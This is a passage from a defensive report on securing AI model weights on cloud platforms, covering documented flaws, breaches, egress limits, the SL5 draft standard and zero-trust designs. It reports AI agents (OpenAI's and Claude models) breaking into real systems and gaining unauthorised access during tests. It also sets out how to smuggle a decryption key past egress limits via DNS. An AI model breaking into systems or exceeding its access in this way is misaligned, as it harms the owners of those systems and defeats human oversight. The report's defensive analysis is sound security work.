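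The files included adapters, the extra weights of fine-tuned language models. Vertex AI blocked users from exporting these models only in its web console, so the researchers were able to copy the adapters directly from storage. They then matched the copied files to entries in their own model registry.

The platform gave each deployed model access to the files of all the others in the project, which made the project an implicit trust zone. A company that tried out a tampered model from a public hub could have let the attacker take all its deployed models.

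The other flaw involved custom jobs, in which a user supplies code to train or adapt a model. Anyone allowed to create such a job could take over the service account that ran it. That account could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the project, so any user who could start a training run could effectively steal or overwrite production weights.

Google fixed both flaws, and Unit 42 reports no victims. Unit 42 advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, to keep testing separate from production, and to validate every model before deployment.

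### Default permissions of deployed agents

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed that AI agents on Vertex AI had a similar problem. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that revealed the credentials of its service account. By default, that account could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. If a company kept its model weights in that project, an agent built for an unrelated task, such as answering questions about holiday allowances, could have read them.

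The permissions were broad from the start, as with Google Cloud's default service account for ordinary programs. The design depended on each agent using only the permissions its job required. But an agent runs whatever code its developer included, which may have been written by someone the developer doesn't know.

The same credentials let the researchers download restricted Google software, including the program images that run agents. The agent's access token also covered Gmail and Google Drive, but the token alone was not enough to read a customer's mail or documents. That requires a separate permission, which Google doesn't grant by default.

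Google changed how developers deploy agents and revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses. It recommended that customers replace the default account with a dedicated one that has only the permissions the agent needs. This works, but customers must discover the problem and make the change themselves. Google also told Unit 42 that other controls prevent the service account from altering production images, so an attacker could not have used it to tamper with the software that other customers run. Unit 42 describes no real attack of this kind.

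### Uploads to a stranger's bucket

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), published in June, examined the Python library that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI before deploying them. If a developer didn't choose a bucket, the library built a name from the project's identifier and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, and project identifiers are often public. The library checked that a bucket with this name existed, but not that it belonged to the developer's project.

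An attacker with no access to the victim's project could therefore register the name in advance, receive the victim's model, and replace it before Vertex AI fetched it. Hadad measured a gap of about 2.5 seconds between upload and fetch, and an automated program made the swap in 1.4 seconds. The test model used a pickle-based format, so the replacement could run code when the serving program loaded it.

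Hadad then obtained the serving program's token. As in the 2024 research, the token belonged to an account named custom-online-prediction and gave read access to models from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its trained weights. Evidently, either Google's fixes after *ModeLeak* had not confined this account to one deployment, or a later change had widened its access again.

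The attack worked only if the developer relied on the default bucket and that bucket didn't already exist in the region. Many established projects would have been safe, but a new project could easily meet both conditions. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no attacks using the flaw.

Google received the report on 5 March 2026. It added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. The faulty code was in a library on customers' machines, so customers had to upgrade every notebook and pipeline that used it.

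Here the developer was genuine and had permission to upload, but the library failed to authenticate the destination. Discussions of zero trust mostly concern whether the person or program making a request is genuine, but a model owner also has to authenticate the destination of a transfer.

Google had recently fixed a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-2473, in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, predictable bucket names let an outsider run code in another customer's environment and steal or poison models. Google rated the flaw high severity and said customers didn't need to do anything. In an assessment included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed no exploitation.

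Google published that bulletin on 20 February, two weeks before it received Hadad's report. It had fixed the mistake in Experiments in version 1.133.0, but Hadad found that the upload feature still had the same mistake in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

### Abandoned model names

Predictable names also create security risks on public model hubs. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the author's name and the model's name. After an author deletes their account, anyone who registers the author's old name can publish a different model at the same address. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) tested what happens when cloud platforms and other software still refer to such addresses.

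If the author deletes the account without transferring the model, the old address stops working, and a user will probably notice. The change is much harder to spot if the author first transfers the model to a new owner, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same programs download the stranger's model without an error.

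Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google's catalogue still marked some of these models as verified for deployment, although their authors' accounts no longer existed. For each platform, the researchers took over one name, uploaded a model with hidden code under it and deployed the model from the catalogue. On Vertex AI, this gave them control of a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint running the model, which they describe as a way into the customer's wider environment.

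Beyond these two companies, thousands of open-source projects contained names that an attacker could register. Google's hub Kaggle also offered several affected models.

Google responded by scanning its catalogue daily and blocking the deployment of models whose authors have disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but described no similar fix by either company. They warned in September 2025 that the risk remained, though they named no real victims.

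All these systems treated a name as lasting proof of who published a model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying an exact version by its commit identifier, which a new owner can't simply attach to different files. For important systems, they recommend keeping a vetted copy in storage the company controls.

### Storage locked for ransom

In early 2025, criminals used an ordinary storage feature to lock companies out of their files on AWS. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) identifies two victims of a group it calls Codefinger. Both were software developers, according to TechRadar's *AWS S3 feature abused by ransomware hackers to encrypt storage buckets*. Neither account mentions models, but the attack would work equally well on a bucket of model weights.

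The criminals used AWS access keys that the victims had exposed or lost. They had the storage service encrypt the victims' files under customer-supplied encryption keys that only the criminals knew. AWS doesn't keep such keys, so it couldn't help the victims recover their files. The criminals also scheduled the files for deletion within seven days to pressure the victims.

The storage service worked as designed and accepted requests from anyone with a valid access key. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* reports an increase in unusual encryption activity, which suggests more attempts than the two Halcyon found. AWS advised customers to use short-term credentials instead of permanent keys.

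AWS later announced in *Advanced notice* that from April 2026 it would disable customer-supplied keys by default on new buckets, and on existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. It left all existing buckets in other accounts unchanged, so a company that once experimented with the feature may still have it enabled on the bucket that holds its models. Where the feature is disabled, an attacker with permission to change the bucket's encryption settings could presumably turn it back on.

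The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* recommends versioning, which keeps the earlier copy when someone overwrites a file. Versioning is inexpensive for model weights because released versions rarely change. It works only if an attacker with a stolen access key can't also delete the earlier copies.

### Break-ins at Hugging Face and Fireworks AI

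Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion that began with a malicious dataset. The company's processing system ran code hidden in the dataset, which gave the intruder access to one machine. The intruder collected credentials there and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing them.

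The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. It closed the routes used in the attack, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. When it published this account, it was still investigating whether the attack had affected any customer or partner data.

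The same OpenAI agents also broke into a system hosted by Modal Labs, a cloud company that rents out computing power for AI. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the weakness was in a customer's code, not in Modal's platform. Even if a cloud provider isolates its customers from one another, an attacker can still break into one customer's system through a flaw in that customer's code.

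The break-ins at Fireworks AI come closer to a confirmed theft of weights. Fireworks runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials without authorisation to reach customer accounts. Later that month, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and through it ran their own program on those machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money.

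Fireworks confirmed that the attack had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) specifies unfinished model weights. Claims Journal connects the models to the first break-in, but 杨 presents the second as the source of the larger leak. Neither gives the number or size of the models, or makes clear whether the attackers copied complete files.

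It is therefore reasonable to treat this as a confirmed breach of model files on a cloud platform, but not as proof that someone has a working copy of a valuable model. The description of the files as "incomplete" is not very reassuring if they were late checkpoints.

The attackers may have wanted access to the hosted models more than the weights. Fireworks linked the break-ins to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day at some organisations. Stolen access is easier to sell than stolen weights because the buyer doesn't need hardware to run the model.

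Several of Fireworks' customers were breached as a result. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a maker of office software. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts.

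At the coding company Cursor, a key issued to Fireworks opened a bucket containing records of coding agents' work. Those records contained further credentials. These led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache, so an attack that began as unauthorised reading at one company ended as substitution at another.

Fireworks revoked credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, isolated parts of its network and restricted access to storage. It also moved some training work to a separate environment and temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it had stored there.

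### How representative these cases are

The Vertex AI and model-name findings show what an attacker could have done, but not how often anyone did it. They also don't show that Google's platform is less secure than its competitors', because Unit 42 chose to study Vertex AI repeatedly and Google pays outside researchers who report flaws. The Azure evidence comes from one study of model names, and the AWS case concerns ordinary storage rather than SageMaker, the machine-learning platform.

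Commercial interests also affect which problems become public, because security companies have little reason to publish studies showing that a platform's defences worked. Palo Alto Networks sells products that look for excessive permissions, and Halcyon sells protection against ransomware. Their technical findings are still credible, since Google changed its software after Unit 42's reports and AWS eventually changed its default.

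Real attacks are most visible when the criminals want money, because the victim receives a ransom note or, in LLMjacking, a large bill. Someone who quietly copies weights causes neither, and a company that detects such a theft may not disclose it. The small number of publicly confirmed weight thefts is therefore weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

More flaws will probably be found soon. Hadad used a language model to search Google's library for suspicious code, a method attackers can also use, and says work that once took days now goes much faster.

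### Which defences would have stopped the attacks

The table gives the step at which each defence, considered separately, would have helped. A dagger (†) marks an answer based on a source's advice or findings. The other answers are inferences from how the attack worked.

| Case | Client-side encryption | Signature check before loading | Narrower permissions | Network boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
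| Doctored model reads the others, 2024 | At copying, if the shared account couldn't obtain the keys | At deployment, if the company signed only models it had reviewed | At deployment, by limiting who can deploy†. At copying, by limiting each model to its own files | At copying, if test models ran apart from production† |
| Training job takes over a powerful account, 2024 | Against reading, if the account couldn't obtain the keys. Not against deletion | Against replaced weights, at loading. Not against theft | At the first request for another bucket | No, the job was already inside |
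| Agent reads every bucket, 2026 | At copying, if the agent's account couldn't obtain the keys | No | At copying, with a dedicated account† | No, the agent was already inside |
| Upload to a stranger's bucket, 2026 | Against reading the original. Not against replacing it, unless the loader refused unencrypted files | At loading, before the replacement's code ran | Not against the swap. Afterwards, by keeping the stolen token away from other models | At upload, but only with a rule that allows the company's own buckets alone |
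| CVE-2026-2473, 2026 | Probably as in the row above | Probably as in the row above | Probably as in the row above | Probably as in the row above |
| Reused model names, 2025 | No, the attacker supplies the model | At loading, with a fixed signer. A fixed commit also works† | After loading, by limiting the damage, as on Google's platform† | At download, if servers could reach only a vetted private copy† |
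| Storage ransomware, 2025 | No, criminals can lock ciphertext too | No, it detects the damage but can't undo it | At locking, by forbidding customer-supplied keys† | At the first request, if the bucket refused outside networks |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | At copying, unless the stolen credentials also gave access to the keys | No, the platform has to process strangers' files | After entry, by limiting what one machine's credentials could reach | Not at entry. Internal barriers could have slowed the spread |
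| Fireworks AI break-ins, 2026 | For stored copies only, if the stolen credentials couldn't unlock them | No, not against theft | At first use of customers' keys, by limiting what each could open† | At first use of customers' keys, if they worked only from approved networks† |

Narrower permissions help in almost every row, though often only after the attacker has got in. In most of these cases, the attacker used a valid identity to do something the policy allowed, so checking each request separately would not have blocked the attack.

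Encryption alone might not have stopped the theft in the 2024 demonstration, because all the deployed models shared one service account. If a key service had released keys to that account, an attacker could have used the doctored model to get the keys to every other model. Each deployment would have needed its own identity or attestation.

Even then, client-side encryption may not fit a managed platform. Vertex AI's standard serving program needs files it can read, so the owner would have to supply a program that obtains the key and decrypts the model. When an owner fine-tunes a model inside the platform, the platform creates and stores the adapter before the owner can encrypt it.

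To stop this kind of attack, a signature check also has to happen before the serving program starts to rebuild the model. In Hadad's demonstration, the malicious code ran as soon as rebuilding began, before the program had checked what kind of object the file contained.

A conventional firewall would have done little to stop the misdirected upload, because the victim's and attacker's buckets are both part of the same Google storage service. The cloud provider has to enforce a rule about which customers' buckets a program may use. But a simple network restriction might have stopped the ransomware. The criminals had valid access keys, and a bucket that also required requests to come from the company's own network would have rejected theirs unless they had first broken into that network.

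## How do zero-trust designs compare with perimeter security for AI workloads?

A company that rents machines from a cloud provider can still have a perimeter, although it owns no cables or firewalls. It writes the rules for which machines can exchange traffic, and the provider's software enforces them. This boundary is more useful for protecting model weights than payroll records, because a thief has to get most of a very large model out.

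### What a perimeter means in a cloud

The basic unit of a cloud perimeter is a private network, a group of rented machines that outsiders can't reach directly from the internet. Storage needs more work because a bucket belongs to a service shared by all the provider's customers, which normally answers requests from anywhere. A private endpoint gives the storage service an address inside the private network, so an inference server can fetch weights without using the internet. The bucket still accepts requests from the internet until the customer adds a rule that makes it refuse any request that doesn't come through the endpoint.

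A service perimeter surrounds the provider's shared services instead of the customer's machines. Google's version, VPC Service Controls, blocks requests that cross the boundary even when the requester's permissions would otherwise allow them. This matters because someone with the right permissions can steal a model without downloading it, by having the storage service copy the files to a bucket in another account. The data then travels over the provider's own network and bypasses any firewall on the customer's private network.

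The last part is restricting outbound traffic so that servers can open connections only to a short list of destinations. An inference server needs very few, mainly the storage service and the key service. The list should name the company's own buckets, not the whole storage service. An attacker can hide small amounts of stolen data in the servers' DNS lookups.

A configuration mistake can make any of these controls fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured.

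### Three designs against the four attackers

A company has a perimeter-only design if it keeps its customer-service model in a bucket that accepts requests only from the company's private network, and every program on that network can read the weights. The version 8 deployment is a zero-trust-only design if its storage and key services accept requests from any network. In a combined design, the company puts the version 8 deployment behind a network boundary and adds an egress limit.

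| Attacker | Perimeter only | Zero trust only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen storage credential | Gets nothing without first entering the network, then gets readable weights | Gets ciphertext from anywhere until the credential expires | Gets nothing without first entering the network, then gets ciphertext |
| Insider | Can read the weights from any machine on the network | Can read only what the job requires | Can read only what the job requires, and can't send much out |
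| Compromised workload | Can read the weights, whatever the program's purpose | Can read the weights only by taking over a program that uses them | Must also get the weights past the egress limit |
| Service provider | Can read the weights | Gets ciphertext, unless the hardware has a flaw | Gets ciphertext, unless the hardware has a flaw |

The boundary adds little protection against the cloud provider, because the provider's own software enforces it. It helps most against outsiders with stolen credentials and people who already have legitimate access to the weights.

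Zero trust can also help detect some misuse of legitimate access. Rose and colleagues distinguish a policy engine that evaluates each request alone from one that also uses the requester's recent behaviour. Their example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. The same check could flag a researcher who usually loads one model a week but requests twelve in one night. It would miss a researcher who steals only the model they need for that week's work.

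### The case for an egress limit

An egress limit doesn't depend on identifying the thief. The time it takes to send a file is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

Transferring a 1 TB model (8 trillion bits) out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

| What leaves | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
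| 140 GB model | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours | 13 days |
| 100 MB adapter | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 32-byte data key | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

The strongest argument for a perimeter is that an egress limit would slow the theft of a large model even when the attacker's requests pass zero-trust checks. Those checks accept any request that the policy allows, as they would have in most of the recent platform attacks. A thief who uses a stolen administrator account, a bribed engineer's help or an unknown flaw in the inference server still has to send the same number of bytes through the same outbound connection.

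The limit gives a security team more time to detect a transfer, which helps only if somebody is watching. The team has a reasonable chance of noticing a transfer that runs for 93 days, but much less chance of noticing one that finishes in two hours on a Saturday night.

The thief can also shrink the model first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen reduces a 1 TB model to about 250 GB, which takes 23 days to transfer at 1 Mbit/s. If the company adapted a public model, the thief may need only the adapter. An egress limit also doesn't stop someone from deleting a model or replacing it with a doctored one.

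The lowest workable limit depends on how much data the servers have to send out. At about four bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s carries roughly 31,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for a research group. A popular service that produces a million tokens a second needs about 32 Mbit/s. A thief who used all of that bandwidth could copy out 1 TB in just under three days, but users would stop getting answers. A more careful thief who used a tenth of it would need about a month. The limit therefore protects a popular model less than an equally large one with few users, and less still if the service returns images or video.

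Anthropic introduced such limits for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a set of safeguards meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states. It called the limits preliminary and expected to eventually set them low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights undetected. The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

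In a longer report, Anthropic wrote that many of its more than 100 new controls follow established practice, but that the egress limits are more experimental than the rest. To set up the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic combined the limits with access controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic placed nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3.

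### How encryption can defeat an egress limit

An egress limit works only if the thief has to carry the model out through the limited exit. With client-side encryption, an attacker may be able to avoid that:

1. The attacker copies the encrypted files from the cloud bucket, which is outside the limited area. This can take months, and the files are useless so far.
2. The attacker takes over an inference server inside the limited area, while it has the data key in memory.
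3. The attacker sends out the 32-byte key and decrypts the files elsewhere.

At 1 Mbit/s, sending out the key takes about a quarter of a millisecond. Written as text, the key is 52 characters long and fits in a single DNS lookup. Using a separate data key for each of a model's 30 files adds little protection, since 30 keys total 960 bytes. No workable egress limit can stop this, and traffic monitoring is unlikely to detect it.

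One remedy is to keep every encrypted copy, including backups, behind the same limit. This gives up some of the convenience of cloud storage, and it doesn't work if the provider is the attacker. Another remedy is to expose the key for less time. A server needs the data key only while it loads the model, so the loader should erase the key as soon as it finishes. An attacker who arrives a week later then finds only the weights, which are large. The access policy must also refuse to release the key to that server again, for example by allowing the server to unwrap it only in the first hour after startup.

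Cryptographers have also proposed making the key gigabytes long so that it can't leak either. For most owners, promptly erasing an ordinary key is much simpler. It is safest to keep the key in hardware that the server's software can't read, and the most ambitious plan for protecting weights includes this measure.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force published that plan in March 2026 as version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. The task force is a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

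In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. It has years to work, up to $1 billion to spend on an operation, and access to a state's infrastructure. They expect such an adversary to be most interested in a developer whose models can nearly do AI research by themselves.

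The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, linked by encrypted connections. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the protected models. Only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference, run there. Each enclave must be in one building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. To stay under the cap, a developer can process results inside the enclave first, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

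The enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there, which would rule out the notebooks that many researchers use. Experiments written by a model run on confined machines elsewhere in the SL5 network.

The AI chips must verify each other's identity before exchanging data and use attestation to prove that they are running approved firmware. They decrypt data internally and keep their keys in a part of the chip that the host computer can't read. This addresses the small-key problem, as long as the chip doesn't release the keys some other way. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and two people must approve operations on the weights.

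The SL5 draft therefore keeps a hard outer boundary and adds zero-trust checks inside it. Chips are not trusted merely because they share a room, and a program is not allowed to run merely because it is already on the network. Rose and colleagues consider a design in which a resource has no network access and people can reach it only through a connected terminal. They call it "disproportionately restrictive in the majority of cases". The SL5 draft is for the rare cases where that much restriction may be justified.

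Thiergart and colleagues give no figures for the cap on outbound data, and they acknowledge that it works only if a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. They don't know whether long-distance links can withstand this adversary. If the links can't, a developer may be unable to train one model across several sites, since training exchanges far more data than the cap allows. The researchers also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

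Current chips are also inadequate. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the host processor's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks. Even if each program is signed, an attacker who controls the host might run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip's firmware could enforce an approved sequence.

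Developers may not be able to build isolated networks in time. In its May 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic said initial discussions had left it sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase of its research into them. The company had previously described egress limits as a step towards isolated networks, so for now security may depend more on those limits.

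The draft also doesn't describe how to run a public chat service, because nothing on the SL5 network is publicly accessible. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart listed whether inference can continue at all under SL5 as an open question. RAND has tried to answer it with a separate design for SL5 inference centres that uses one-way data links.

### Threats to zero trust itself

A company that adopts zero trust also has new things to defend. Rose and colleagues list seven kinds of threat, and the middle column below shows how each applies to a stored model.

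| Threat | Example for a model | NIST's suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Subverted policy decisions | An administrator adds a rule that lets another program read the weights | Log and audit every change to the configuration |
| Denial of service | Nobody can reach the key service, so new servers can't start | Run policy enforcement in several places |
| Stolen credentials and insiders | A thief reads every model that an engineer can read | Require more than a password, and look for unusual behaviour |
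| Poor visibility of network traffic | A theft looks like any other encrypted transfer | Analyse sizes, destinations and other details that stay visible |
| Theft of logs and policies | The policies show which account can read the weights | Give these records the strictest access rules |
| Dependence on one supplier's formats | The company can't easily move its policies to another cloud | Consider switching costs before buying |
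| Software agents as administrators | An attacker tricks an agent into granting access | Review the agent's decisions and correct its errors |

Subverted policy decisions are the most serious of these for a model owner. A perimeter-only design has a similar weakness, since an administrator can change a firewall rule, but zero trust relies on the policy engine for every decision, so one bad rule can undo much of its protection. A separate boundary limits the damage, but only if the same person can't change both the policy and the boundary. If an administrator mistakenly lets everyone read the bucket, a network rule still blocks outsiders, and a hardware egress limit stays in force whatever the policy engine decides.

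The threat from software agents has become more pressing since Rose and colleagues wrote about it in 2020. They pointed out that an agent may identify itself with a simple key where a human administrator would need a second proof of identity. They saw how agents should authenticate themselves as an open question. An agent that can edit access policies for model weights should need a person's approval for each change, as an engineer does.

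### Cost, delay, outages and research

A perimeter costs less to run than a full zero-trust design, because one set of network rules covers every program behind it. The version 8 deployment needs an identity server, a key service, attestation checks and a policy for each program. Rose and colleagues advise organisations to inventory their equipment, accounts and data flows before adopting zero trust. Without an inventory, the policy engine may refuse legitimate requests because it has too little information about them. They suggest first running new policies in a mode that allows most requests and records what the policy would have refused.

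Protecting model weights well requires many people under any design. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 safeguards to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security, and reported 5.2% when it introduced them.

Zero-trust checks add little delay for models because most of the checks run when a server starts. Attestation adds only seconds to a download that can take half an hour or more. An egress limit can delay legitimate work far more. At 1 Mbit/s, sending a 140-gigabyte checkpoint to another site takes 13 days, so researchers will ask for an exception. A thief could exploit any exception, and Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls among its next steps.

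A combined design has more parts that can fail. Suppose the network gateway and the key service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Each is down for about 9 hours a year, so new servers, which need both, can't start during about 17.5 hours of the year. The two layers can also interfere with each other. If the company moves its key service to a new address without updating the list of permitted destinations, no server behind the boundary can load a model.

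A plain perimeter is the easiest design for researchers to work with, but also dangerous, because anyone inside can open any model. In *Security*, Thiergart argued that the extreme separation of information in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Her draft standard therefore allows secure offices in cities, connected to the SL5 network.

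A hard perimeter may also keep out people who could notice misuse. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), versions of Claude for US national security run in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need a clearance and work on accredited networks. Anthropic does not currently monitor how these users use the models, though the closed network may not be the only reason.

Competition makes these costs harder to accept. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now treats RAND's SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. The company argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because it could otherwise fall behind. GovAI adds that Anthropic isn't lowering any existing protection.

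### Why most organisations will use both

Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeters indefinitely. Few can rebuild everything at once, so most convert one activity at a time. During this period, attackers may concentrate on the parts that still rely on the old boundary and try to reach the rest from there. A company is exposed in this way if it protects its production model with zero trust but leaves old checkpoints on a shared drive.

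A model owner may be able to adopt zero trust faster. Rose and colleagues say that an organisation with an existing network can rarely build a pure zero-trust system from scratch, but they make a partial exception for new services. A release pipeline for a new model has only a handful of programs, so the company can give each its own identity from the start. The pipeline will still depend on older systems, such as the one that manages employees' accounts.

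Zero-trust and perimeter designs also overlap more than the slogans suggest. Rose and colleagues describe one zero-trust deployment that puts a gateway at the edge of a data centre or private cloud, and another that puts small groups of resources on their own network segments, each with its own gateway. They allow access policies to take into account where a request comes from, as long as location alone isn't grounds for trust. A storage bucket for model weights that requires both a valid workload identity and a request from the production network fits their definition well.

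### How good the evidence is

The evidence that zero trust reduces breaches is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2020, Rose and colleagues surveyed the available products and judged them too immature for widespread adoption. They expected a well-built zero-trust system to be more secure than a traditional perimeter, but wrote that measures of its success still had to be developed. They also found too few large deployments to study how employees behave in them.

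The 19 example implementations in NIST's later practice guide show that organisations can build working zero-trust systems from commercial products, but they do not show that these systems reduce breaches.

Any reduction in breaches from zero trust would be hard to measure. Companies that adopt it often improve their monitoring and replace old software at the same time, so anyone who simply compared them with other companies would credit zero trust with the effects of all three changes. Better monitoring could even make the adopters look worse, because they would discover more break-ins. A convincing study would follow similar companies before and after the change and measure both how many intruders got in and how far they got. There are far too few confirmed cases of model theft for such a study.

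The evidence for zero trust's individual mechanisms is stronger than the evidence for complete systems. For example, the published attacks on Vertex AI are good evidence for least privilege, but least privilege is only one part of zero trust, so the attacks are weaker evidence for the value of buying a complete system.

There is also no public record of thefts that egress limits have prevented. The arithmetic behind the limits is reliable, but it doesn't show whether a company has found every route data could take out or whether its staff would react in time. A company can test both by having a trusted team try to smuggle out a large dummy file. Thiergart and colleagues include regular tests like this in the SL5 draft, though each organisation chooses how often to run them.

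### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies generally recommend both zero trust and perimeter security. In April 2024, security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They advise organisations to apply zero-trust principles to AI systems and assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. They also advise isolating the storage of model weights, for example in a separate, highly restricted enclave.

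NIST has been adapting its general security guidance to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays that adjust its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including one for AI developers. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and countering attacks that use AI. The SL5 draft is also an overlay on NIST's catalogue, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

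According to *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, the US Department of Defense's general zero-trust plan sets out 45 capabilities and 152 activities, with fiscal year 2027 as its planning horizon. The paper argues that this guidance leaves a gap because NIST's main zero-trust document, SP 800-207, does not mention model artifacts, the origin of training data or attacks on running models.

SP 800-207 discusses machine learning only as a tool for defenders, to classify encrypted traffic and help administer networks. But a storage bucket of model weights and an inference server both count as resources under its first tenet, and their owner can apply its rules on identity, least privilege and logging as written.

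SP 800-207 leaves gaps where models differ from other data. It tells an organisation to monitor the integrity of everything it owns, but it doesn't explain how to check that a file of weights is the one the trainer produced. It also doesn't cover weights that are readable in a GPU's memory, or a correctly signed model that acquired a backdoor during training. An owner who followed it carefully could establish which server had read a particular version of a model, but would still need a model signature to know that the server had loaded the right files.
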